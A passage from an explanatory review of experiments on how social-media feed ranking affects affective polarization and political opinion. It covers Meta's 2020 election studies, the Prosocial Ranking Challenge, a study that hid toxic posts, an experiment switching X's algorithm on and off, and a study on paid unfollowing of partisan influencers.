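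Facebook changed the ranking of its standard feed, which served as the control, during these experiments because it feared that false claims of voter fraud would spread after the election. Meta introduced 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, which Guess and colleagues did not mention in their article. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the change in ranking affects the comparison between ranked and chronological feeds.

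Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data on views of links to more than a thousand news outlets, which the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy. From election day, November 3, 2020, until March 8, 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower than at other times in the surrounding year. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Part of that protection came from temporary measures, but readers could credit it all to Facebook's usual algorithm.

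A rough calculation suggests that, without the emergency measures, the ranked feed would still have contained 22 to 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, compared with 41 percent less in the experiment. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy posts is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have produced 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78. But the period that Bagchi and colleagues identified covers only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to about 68.

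The two teams measured different things, so this is only an indication. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to low-rated news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by sources with two or more reports of misinformation. False claims about the election may also have surged in November, in which case Meta's measures did more than the 24 percent suggests.

Some of the changes began before election day. The timeline in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists adjustments to the feed's algorithm on at least five dates between September 29 and October 21, 2020. According to Iyer's summary of another paper from the project, views of widely shared misinformation had dropped almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote. The control group may therefore have had an ordinary Facebook feed only briefly, if at all.

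The emergency measures affected the three experiments differently. A chronological feed has no ranking to adjust, so in the experiment that tested one, the measures probably changed the control group's feed much more than the treated group's. That experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm. If the measures also reduced hostile posts, it understated what a chronological feed would achieve in normal times. In the other two experiments, both groups still had ranked feeds, so the measures presumably affected both. The comparison remained fair, but the platform was calmer, so the treatments had less inflammatory material to remove.

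The randomization is still valid, so the difference between the groups is a sound estimate of the chronological feed's effect in those months. But the dispute limits how far the result applies to other months, including the years when critics say Facebook was making Americans more hostile to each other. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure affective polarization. They suggest that other findings of the experiment might also depend on the emergency measures, if people who see less misinformation also see less partisan news, but they do not test this.

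The researchers who ran the experiment replied that they had always compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they agreed readers should not extend the results to other algorithms, and pointed out that the original article had said ranking changes might affect its interpretation. They maintained their overall conclusions stood. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been open about the measures.

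Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor whom the project had appointed to observe and evaluate it, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much among themselves. *Science* published the criticism in September 2024 alongside an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editors wanted to attach a more prominent caution to the original conclusions than a published letter would provide, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

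Bagchi and colleagues argue that preregistration binds researchers to a plan but leaves the platform free to change the feed they are studying. They add that a company that knows the plan could even improve its algorithm temporarily during the study, though they offer no evidence that Meta did so. Meta had announced the measures, and the election gave it an obvious reason for them that was unrelated to the study.

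### How independent the research was

Wagner criticized the collaboration more broadly, arguing that Meta set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. He called this "independence by permission" and did not want future projects to copy it. But he judged the studies themselves to be rigorous, transparent and ethical.

The academics controlled the analysis and text, preregistered their studies, and were promised that Meta could not block publication. These safeguards make it unlikely that Meta suppressed an unwelcome estimate. Other researchers can apply to a University of Michigan archive for the anonymized data, but the archive vets each request and allows the data to be used only for research on elections or checks of the published results.

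They cannot check everything in this way. Meta's software classified users as liberal, posts as uncivil and sources as untrustworthy, and Meta's code prepared the records. Errors in these steps would most affect the figures on exposure. The polarization estimates come from participants' survey answers, which a faulty classifier cannot change directly, though it could still weaken a treatment. If the software misclassified someone's politics, for example, Facebook would have demoted the wrong posts, and the experiment would have underestimated the effect of demoting the right ones.

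Influence over the research agenda is harder to correct with safeguards on analysis, because it determines which experiments are run. The three feed experiments changed the order of posts, the presence of reshares and the political leaning of sources. None specifically targeted hostile political posts, as the experiment that changed users' feelings on X did. That may reflect the debates of 2020, when Facebook's critics talked mostly about echo chambers and viral falsehoods, and the academics had their own reasons for testing those ideas. The null results cover a narrower set of changes than the phrase "Facebook's algorithm does not polarize" suggests.

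Repeating the experiments would require Meta's cooperation again, and the platform has since changed. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, quoted by Rizoiu, concede that the treatment they tested "is no longer possible" there.

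## Five alternative rankings tested over several months

Like the ten-day experiment on X, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested ways to reduce hostility between the parties, but it ran for months. From September 2024 until early 2025, Stray and colleagues altered Americans' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, using five rankings that they hoped would have social benefits. People became slightly less polarized, but the results give little information about how that change developed over the months.

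The researchers used a browser extension similar to the one in the ten-day experiment. It could reorder, remove or add posts among the first 50 or so that a platform supplied. All participants kept their normal feed for at least two weeks after signing up.

More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed the first questionnaire and kept the extension for at least a week. About 62 percent of them were Democrats or leaned that way. The control group was twice as large as each of the five treatment groups. The project cost almost a million dollars, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*.

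### What each ranking did to a feed

Three of the rankings won a contest judged by academics. The other two used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for testing them.

**Uprank Bridging** scored posts and comments for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It put those with the highest average score first.

**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** started from the same average and subtracted two penalties:

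score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders. Toxicity includes insults and threats. A carefully argued attack on Republicans might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, while a bland holiday caption scores 0.2 for bridging and zero for the rest. Uprank Bridging would put the attack first. With the penalties, which subtract half of each of the other two scores, the attack falls to 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and the caption comes first. Both rankings only reordered the platform's posts, moving the average post about 15 places in a batch of 50.

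**Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts with posts that contradict common ideas about each party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. It also looked for posts in which a source the participant usually agreed with said something the participant would probably disagree with, and the reverse.

**Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable and interesting. The researchers did not systematically check the model's ratings.

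**Add News** inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, without removing any existing posts. The added posts matched topics already in a person's feed and made up at most 15 percent of that person's daily posts. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

### A small fall in polarization

The study surveyed participants three times, first when they signed up, then in the week before the election of November 5, 2024, and finally between January 10 and 20, 2025, just before the inauguration. The second survey drew 5,700 responses and the third 3,739. Only 53 percent of the 9,386 participants completed either of the later surveys, so the estimates are based on about 5,000 people. Treated and control participants were equally likely to complete a later survey.

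Stray and colleagues compared how much the treated and control groups' answers had changed since the first survey. Their planned main analysis combined all five rankings. Their polarization index, which combined ratings of warmth and social distance for each party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.003 to 0.051.

The average gap between the two thermometer ratings, about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.48 degrees. The interval runs from a reduction of 3.0 degrees to an increase of 0.1, so this result alone is not quite statistically significant.

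The 0.027 figure probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. The thermometer gap had an SD of 35 degrees in this sample, so a change of 1.48 degrees is 0.042 SD. The difference seems to come from how the researchers built the index. They converted each of the four answers to SDs and averaged them, but an average of several answers varies less between people than each answer does. Judging by the published numbers, they apparently did not rescale the average. The change is small in either unit. By the researchers' own comparison, it would reverse about two and a half years of the American trend in affective polarization.

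Treated people became 0.025 SD warmer toward the other party and 0.028 SD cooler toward their own, though neither change is statistically significant on its own. About half of the reduction in the gap between the two feelings therefore seems to come from less enthusiasm for one's own party, but the true split could be quite different.

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered ten primary outcomes before the treatments began, so chance is a more serious concern than in a study with a single outcome. The polarization result has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 2 percent of the time if the rankings had no effect. A strict correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value of 0.005 or less. However, four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, so the researchers did not pick this outcome after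 seeing the results.

The next table gives the results for each ranking, in SDs with 95 percent intervals. The user experience index combines questions about good and bad experiences on the three platforms, and a negative number means a worse experience.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) |
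| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| All five combined | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had significant effects on polarization individually. The rankings' intervals overlap heavily, so these two may not be the most effective. The difference between the two Jigsaw rankings suggests that penalizing outrage may matter more than rewarding compassion, but it is too small to establish this.

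All five estimates point toward less polarization. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford takes this as a sign that the platforms' own algorithms tend to polarize people and that most alternatives would be better. The agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five estimates share a control group. The results of Meta's three feed experiments probably share one too.

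### Outcomes that moved and outcomes that did not

Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This was a secondary outcome, but it fits the idea that the rankings improved people's attitudes toward people outside their own party.

The combined rankings had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, well-being, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. The estimate for people's own support for violence is fairly precise, so a reduction of more than about 0.02 SD is unlikely. Add News was designed to increase knowledge, but its estimated effect on knowledge was slightly negative, with an interval that includes zero.

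The researchers also tried to detect short-term changes by placing a question in people's feeds each week. They chose it at random from a set that covered warmth toward the other party, reactions to the feed, interest in politics, empathy and expected violence. None of the answers differed significantly between treated and control participants, but few people responded. The warmth question received 2,721 answers over the whole study, and the estimated effect was −0.47 with a standard error of 0.46. If those are points on the question's 0-to-10 scale, the 95% interval runs from about −14 to +4 degrees on a 100-degree thermometer. A benefit of 1 or 2 degrees would be too small for these surveys to detect, so they neither support nor undermine the main result.

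Treated participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 percent) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11 percent), but 0.32 more on X (about 11 percent). These changes are small in minutes, but people normally spent little time on these platforms on their computers. Total time across the three fell by about 2 percent, which could be due to chance.

The project's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, does not explain this pattern. Stafford speculates that X had promoted so much infuriating content that people found the alternatives a relief. That would not explain why Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

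An earlier experiment gives platforms more reason to worry about lost activity. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and some of their activity moved to other social media. Their own posts also became less toxic, which supports Stray and colleagues' expectation that the platform-wide effect would be larger.

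The new rankings also made social media slightly less pleasant. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that participants may not have welcomed negative news or challenges to their beliefs. The team also had little chance to test and refine the rankings with users beforehand. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did not clearly make social media less pleasant, which makes it the more attractive of the two rankings with significant effects on polarization.

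### What "six months" covers

Stray and colleagues describe the experiment as lasting six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. No participant had lived with a new ranking for that long when they last reported their feelings. Technical problems delayed some of the rankings, and those that added posts reached Facebook later than the other platforms:

| Rankings | Start | Treatment by the pre-election survey | Treatment by the January survey |
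|---|---|---|---|
| Both Jigsaw rankings | September 6 | About 8 weeks | 18 to 19 weeks |
| The other three, on X and Reddit | October 5 or 6 | 3 to 4 weeks | 14 to 15 weeks |
| The other three, on Facebook | October 21 | 1 to 2 weeks | 12 to 13 weeks |

Some people had even less exposure, because anyone who signed up late still began with two weeks of their normal feed.

The main estimate is a single average across both later surveys, so it does not measure the effect in January alone. About 60 percent of the responses came from the survey before the election. The average exposure was about ten weeks, weighting the two surveys by their responses and the rankings by their number of participants.

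An average cannot show whether the effect grew, held steady or faded. The combined estimate would be about 0.027 SD if the reduction was 0.045 before the election and zero in January, or if it was zero before the election and 0.068 in January. Under the retention model, if 57 percent of the effect survived each week, as the megastudy of civility treatments suggests, it should have been nearly the same size in both surveys. If 90 percent survived, it should have almost doubled between them. Separate estimates could help distinguish these cases, but they would be less precise than the combined one, and the election came between the surveys, so they might not settle the question.

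The researchers planned to start in July, run the rankings for four months and do the final survey just after the election. Recruitment and software took longer than expected, so everything moved back two months. They then scheduled the middle survey before the election because they feared the election result would hide any earlier effect of the rankings.

Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured an equilibrium, meaning that the effect had stopped changing. They note that users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and that most participants had been treated for at least that long by the end. But the three-month figure comes from industry experience with how people use platforms, and feelings toward a party may adjust faster or slower. Even usage can take longer to settle, as it did in Facebook's two-year test of quality controls. Most of the survey responses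 also came from before the election, when three of the five rankings had run for a month or less, so the main estimate could not reflect only an equilibrium.

The project's summary goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The combined estimate cannot show whether the effects compound. The experiment measured a sustained effect while the ranking was in use, but there is no evidence that the effect lasts after the ranking is removed. The researchers began removing the extension in February 2025, after the final survey, and report no later survey.

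### Ten days and several months compared

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 degrees from the ten-day experiment on X measure different things, although Stray and colleagues present them as similar. In the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings toward the other side. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between feelings toward the two sides, and cooling toward one's own side contributed to it.

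Only the longer experiment's 0.025 SD increase in warmth toward the other side is directly comparable with what Piccardi and colleagues measured. If those ratings have an SD of 25 degrees, the increase is about 0.6 degrees, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.5. That is less than a third of the increase they found, although both intervals are wide enough that the effects could be equal.

This appears to be evidence against accumulation. If a feed warmed people's feelings by 2.1 degrees each week and 90 percent of the effect persisted from one week to the next, the total after ten weeks would be almost 14 degrees. If 57 percent persisted, it would be about 5 degrees. The longer experiment showed no effect as large as either.

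The calculation assumes that the five rankings influenced participants as strongly each week as the changed feed on X did, which is unlikely. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites with the extension running, while those in the ten-day experiment spent more than 40 minutes a day on X. About half of the Challenge's participants said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day, so they probably saw most of their content on phones or other sites, where the extension did not change it.

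If the weekly influence was proportional to time spent, it would be about a fifth of 2.1 degrees, or 0.4. If 57 percent of the effect carried over each week, the accumulated effect would level off at about 0.9 degrees, which fits the estimate of 0.6 well. If 90 percent carried over, it would reach 2.6 degrees after ten weeks, above the interval. But if each minute also had half as much influence as on X, the prediction would fall to 1.3 degrees and fit again. Slow accumulation of a weak influence is therefore hard to distinguish from rapid fading of a stronger one.

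There are good reasons to expect the five longer-running rankings to have a weaker influence per minute than the reduced-exposure trial. In that trial, Piccardi and colleagues moved nearly all the posts they flagged as hostile out of sight. Only one of the five rankings penalized hostility directly, and it did so by reordering a batch of posts, many of which people would still have reached. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people who saw little political content, whereas Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who used at least one of the three platforms on a computer for a large enough share of the time, including people who came for hobbies or family photographs.

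The effect may also depend on the platform. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, the polarization index fell by only 0.015 SD, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.016. Much of the overall effect may have come from X, where the ten-day experiment took place, but the subgroup is too small to establish that the rankings worked less well on other platforms.

The two experiments did find effects in the same direction, and their results suggest that treatments of this strength are unlikely to cause very large changes in feelings within a few months. The results don't show how much a stronger treatment, applied to everything people see, would change feelings in the same time.

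### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger treatment on the same three platforms. For six weeks, the study's extension hid every post or comment that Jigsaw's classifier predicted at least a third of readers would consider toxic. For some participants, it also hid language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders. Toxic posts fell from 7.75 to 0.05 percent of what people saw.

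Half of the control group had normal feeds. For the other half, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random, which let the researchers check whether people were reacting to the loss of toxic posts or to seeing fewer posts. The study ran during the 2024 election campaign and again in the summer of 2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 provided the data for the main analysis.

Removing toxic posts made people's mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness also rose by 0.34 SD. The researchers suggest that even hostile exchanges can give people a sense of company.

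The published paper does not estimate the effect on affective polarization. The researchers measured polarization in the same questionnaires but reserved it for a separate study, *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), which was registered with polarization as a primary outcome. The registry entry lists no results, but it includes a calculation that the study would need 2,578 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD. With 664 people, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.2 SD, or 7 degrees if the gap varies as much as it did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A null result from a sample of that size would not rule out a benefit several times larger than the one Stray and colleagues found.

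On Facebook, 48 percent of toxic political posts favoured the reader's own side, 11 percent favoured the other, and the rest were unclear. On X, the figures were 44 and 15 percent. A toxicity filter therefore removes more attacks by people who share the reader's politics than by opponents. Attacks from the reader's own side may make readers colder toward opponents, but they may also reassure readers that others agree with them, so removing them could both reduce polarization and increase loneliness.

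The researchers surveyed participants again after twelve weeks. In separate estimates for each survey, symptoms were 0.17 SD higher than in the control group at six weeks and 0.13 SD higher at twelve. Participants kept the extension after the sixth week, but it is unclear whether the filter stayed on. The twelve-week difference could therefore reflect either continued filtering or some of the harm persisting after the feed returned to normal.

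Milder changes to a feed may avoid this harm. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking moved toxic posts down without hiding them, and well-being hardly changed (interval −0.05 to 0.06 SD). However, the study measured how often people felt cheerful, calm or rested, not symptoms of anxiety and depression. Participants also spent only minutes a day on the altered feeds, so heavier use could still cause comparable harm.

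## Experiments in which changed follow lists carry the effect forward

Exposure can continue after an experiment ends, contrary to the retention model's assumption, because people choose some of what their feed contains by following accounts and can change that list during the experiment. Suppose a ranking algorithm shows someone a combative commentator who is new to them, and they follow the commentator. The posts will keep arriving even if researchers switch the algorithm off the next day. Each post may affect the reader for only a few days, but new ones replace it, so the difference between this reader and someone who never saw the commentator could last for years.

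Follow lists change slowly. Over six months, Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Each month 0.52 percent of those follows ended, and at that rate 94 percent would remain after a year. By contrast, the effects of one-off treatments on partisan animosity shrank by roughly 43 to 75 percent each week. People may drop political accounts more readily than health misinformation accounts, and they can scroll past an account without unfollowing it, but the follows ended far more slowly than the treatment effects faded.

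### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this setting without the company's involvement. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they normally used, and randomly assigned each to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later.

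Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. About 85 percent of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check through a browser extension, 89 percent were using the assigned feed.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants had used the ranked feed, which was X's default. For them, random assignment tested what happens when the algorithm goes off, as Meta's chronological-feed experiment did. For the other 24 percent, it tested what happens when the algorithm comes on. The table gives the answers of all four groups at the end:

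| | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Switched off | Ranked throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,841 | 1,918 |
| Policy priorities that match those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |

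The answers of the group that kept a chronological feed throughout differed from those of the other three groups. Seven weeks of the ranked feed brought the answers of people who switched to it close to those of people who had used it all along. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one for the same period barely changed people's answers.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction. The published figures imply an interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect of switching off, so a full reversal of −0.12 SD is very unlikely.

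The two effects differ in size, which would not follow just from one being statistically significant and the other not. Equal and opposite effects would add up to zero, but these add up to 0.14 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24.

### What the ranked feed contained and whom people followed

At the start of the experiment, 784 participants ran the browser extension, and 599 did at the end. The extension saved the first 100 posts each person would see in either feed. Gauthier and colleagues then used the language model Llama 3 to label the posts.

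| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

Ranking added more conservative posts than liberal ones. The conservative share was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feed than in the same person's other feed, and the liberal share was 1.0 point higher. The balance changed more for Democrats. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent of the political posts in their feeds, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents. The ranked feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

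Three extra conservative posts per hundred seems a small cause for a shift in opinion, and the accounts people followed may explain more of it. After the second survey, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their account names. Participants who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD) and more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD) than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

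Gauthier and colleagues compared participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, even for those using the ranked feed, to isolate the role of follow lists. A chronological feed draws on followed accounts, so the algorithm's current choices can't explain a difference in it. The share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher, a 60 percent increase, among people who had been switched to the ranked feed. There was no such difference before the experiment.

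The interval around the 9-point estimate runs from 2.6 to 15.5. Only 599 people supplied feeds at the end, and about 70 of them were in the switched-on group if that group took part at the same rate as everyone else. A few people who followed many conservative activists could have strongly influenced the estimate.

### Why switching off an algorithm can have no effect

Slow fading cannot produce this asymmetry by itself. Suppose the ranked feed eventually moves people's opinions by an amount P, and a share r of the effect survives each week. Someone who switches the feed on for seven weeks moves by P(1 − r^7). Someone who has used it for years and switches it off for seven weeks falls from P to P × r^7, which is a change of the same size in the other direction. The two changes are equal whether effects last for days or for years.

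Turning the algorithm on changes a person's feed more than turning it off, because people keep the accounts they followed while it was on. By the study's figures, ranking directly adds about 3 conservative posts per hundred, and the accounts people then follow add about 9. Someone whose algorithm is turned on therefore ends up with about 12 extra conservative posts per hundred. Turning it off for a long-time user removes only the 3 that ranking added, so about 9 extra posts per hundred remain.

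If the effect on opinion is proportional to the number of extra posts, switching the algorithm off should undo about a quarter of the 0.12 SD effect, or 0.03 SD. That is at the edge of the interval for the measured effect, so the explanation is barely consistent with the result. It also depends heavily on the 9-point estimate, which is uncertain. If new follows added only 2.6 points, switching off should have moved opinion about 0.07 SD in a liberal direction, which the experiment would probably have detected.

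Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same process helps explain why Meta's chronological-feed experiment found no political effects. Its participants already used Facebook or Instagram when the experiment began, and the chronological feed still showed posts from the pages and accounts they had followed under the ranked feed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how those people would have felt if Meta had never introduced ranking.

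The explanation fits some of Meta's results better than others. The chronological feed nearly halved the share of uncivil posts on Facebook, so follow lists did not preserve most of the incivility that ranking had added. In the like-minded experiment, Facebook demoted posts from a participant's own side even when they came from friends and pages the participant had chosen. Follow lists could not have kept that feed the same, yet affective polarization did not change.

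### Other explanations for the asymmetry

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to keep or change their feed, but participants had chosen the feed they started with. Those who started with the chronological feed were slightly older on average (51.6 years against 50.1), more likely to have a college education (63 percent against 56) and more likely to use X for hard news (73 percent against 68). The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. They acknowledge that reweighting cannot remove differences they did not measure, such as a desire for control, which might make a person both choose a chronological feed and react differently to a ranked one.

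Chronological users had also chosen to leave the default feed, so many had probably tried the ranked one, disliked it, and were returning to it in the experiment. Some may already have followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them years earlier, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on a newcomer. Others may have found the unfamiliar feed more striking than a newcomer would.

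People may also remember what they learned from the ranked feed after they stop using it. A long-time user has probably already seen the main arguments against supporting Ukraine, so turning the feed off doesn't erase them and leaving it on adds little. Someone who switches to the ranked feed from a chronological one sees several of these arguments for the first time. This would produce the same asymmetry even if nobody followed any new accounts, and it fits Coppock's finding that effects based on new information fade less.

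A further experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, then return everyone to the chronological feed. For a random half, they could remove the accounts people had followed during those weeks. They would then survey both halves some months later. If the shift in opinion lasted only among people who kept the new accounts, follow lists would be responsible. If it lasted in both halves, learning would be the better explanation.

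Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, and participants answered the final survey while still using their assigned feeds. Gauthier and colleagues write of "persistent effects", but they infer persistence from the asymmetry and the follow lists. A Nature Asia press release (2026) goes further, stating that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". The experiment measured a sustained effect of switching the algorithm on. It is reasonable to predict that this effect would persist after the algorithm is switched off, but nobody has yet tested this.

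### The missing effect on polarization

Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization and strength of partisanship in a single measure, which changed by −0.004 SD when the algorithm was switched on and by 0.002 SD when it was switched off. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 SD for the first estimate. That margin would be a little over 1 degree on a thermometer gap with an SD of 30 degrees.

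The limit for feelings alone is looser. The researchers averaged warmth with partisanship, and few people change party in seven weeks, so an effect on warmth would look smaller in the combined measure. The measure also covers only 3,337 people, presumably because independents have no in-party. Of those people, 2,278 were Democrats, whose views on policy hardly changed either. The conservative shift came from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If Republicans were as common in the switched-on group as in the whole sample, that group included only about 120 of them, too few to detect a change of several degrees in how they felt about Democrats.

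Even so, this experiment is the most direct test of whether turning on a ranking algorithm changes polarization, and it found no effect. The asymmetry shows how Meta's experiment could have missed an effect of past ranking on polarization, but it isn't evidence that such an effect existed.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties may be too rigid to change over a short period. But Piccardi and colleagues changed them on the same platform in a week, so the amount of hostility people see may matter more. Piccardi's team moved about 10 hostile posts per hundred out of sight. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's two feeds in February 2023, five months before Gauthier's experiment began, and found about 3 more partisan attacks per hundred tweets in the ranked one. Piccardi's and Milli's teams defined hostility differently, but if its effect is proportional to the number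 of posts, X's own ranking would change warmth toward the other party by about 0.7 degrees, which would be hard to detect in an experiment the size of Gauthier's.

### Paying people to unfollow partisan influencers

If follow lists can carry an effect forward, deliberately changing them should produce a lasting effect. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel, and colleagues tested this in *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*. In two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, they paid Twitter users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Their feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5 percent compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They were also more satisfied with their feeds, engaged with more accurate news, and did not use Twitter less.

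A percentage improvement is hard to compare with the results of other experiments because its size in degrees depends on the starting point. American partisans gave the other party an average of 20.6 degrees in 2024. If participants began there, an improvement of 23.5 percent would be 4.8 degrees. It would be 2.4 degrees if they began at 10, and 7 if they began at 30.

Van Bavel describes the result differently in The Guardian's *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* (2025), as 23 percent less animosity after a month. Readers could take this to mean a much larger change. If animosity is the distance between a person's rating and 100, it starts at about 79 degrees, and a 23 percent drop would be 18 degrees, far more than the 10.5 points achieved by the best treatment in the megastudy. About 5 degrees is more believable, and would still be more than twice the effect of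 moving hostile posts down for a week.

Unfollowing might have a larger effect because it also removes an account from the Following feed on a phone, whereas a browser extension changes only what people see on a computer. Unfollowing someone is also a deliberate act, which may lead people to reconsider what they thought of that person's opinions. But participants knew exactly what had changed, so some of the initial improvement may reflect a wish to give the expected answer. That wish is less likely to explain a difference six months later, when the payments had long ended.

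Nearly half of the participants declined to follow the accounts again after the study, according to The Guardian. This makes the six-month result easier to explain without assuming that the change in feelings lasts on its own. Suppose the warmth lasts only while the accounts remain unfollowed, and half of the treated group follows them again. An initial effect of 4.8 degrees would then fall to an average of about 2.4 degrees across the group, and could stay there as long as the other half kept its new lists. If the average instead stayed near 4.8 degrees, that would mean the warmth had also lasted among people who returned to their old accounts.

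Van Bavel also reports that people who kept their changed feeds felt less animosity eleven months after the study. This is weaker evidence than the six-month result because participants chose whether to keep the changes, whereas the researchers randomly assigned the offer of payment. People who had warmed most toward the other party, or who had never much enjoyed the partisan accounts, may have been the most likely to keep them, and might have felt less animosity at eleven months whatever their feeds contained. An intention-to-treat comparison would avoid this problem by counting people who had gone back to their old feeds as part of the treated group.

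Even that comparison can mislead if many participants drop out. People who found the unfollowing pointless may be less likely to answer another questionnaire six months later than people who liked the result. If the treated group loses more of its unimpressed members than the control group does, the comparison will overstate how much the treatment warmed participants' feelings.

### Subscribing to news from the other side

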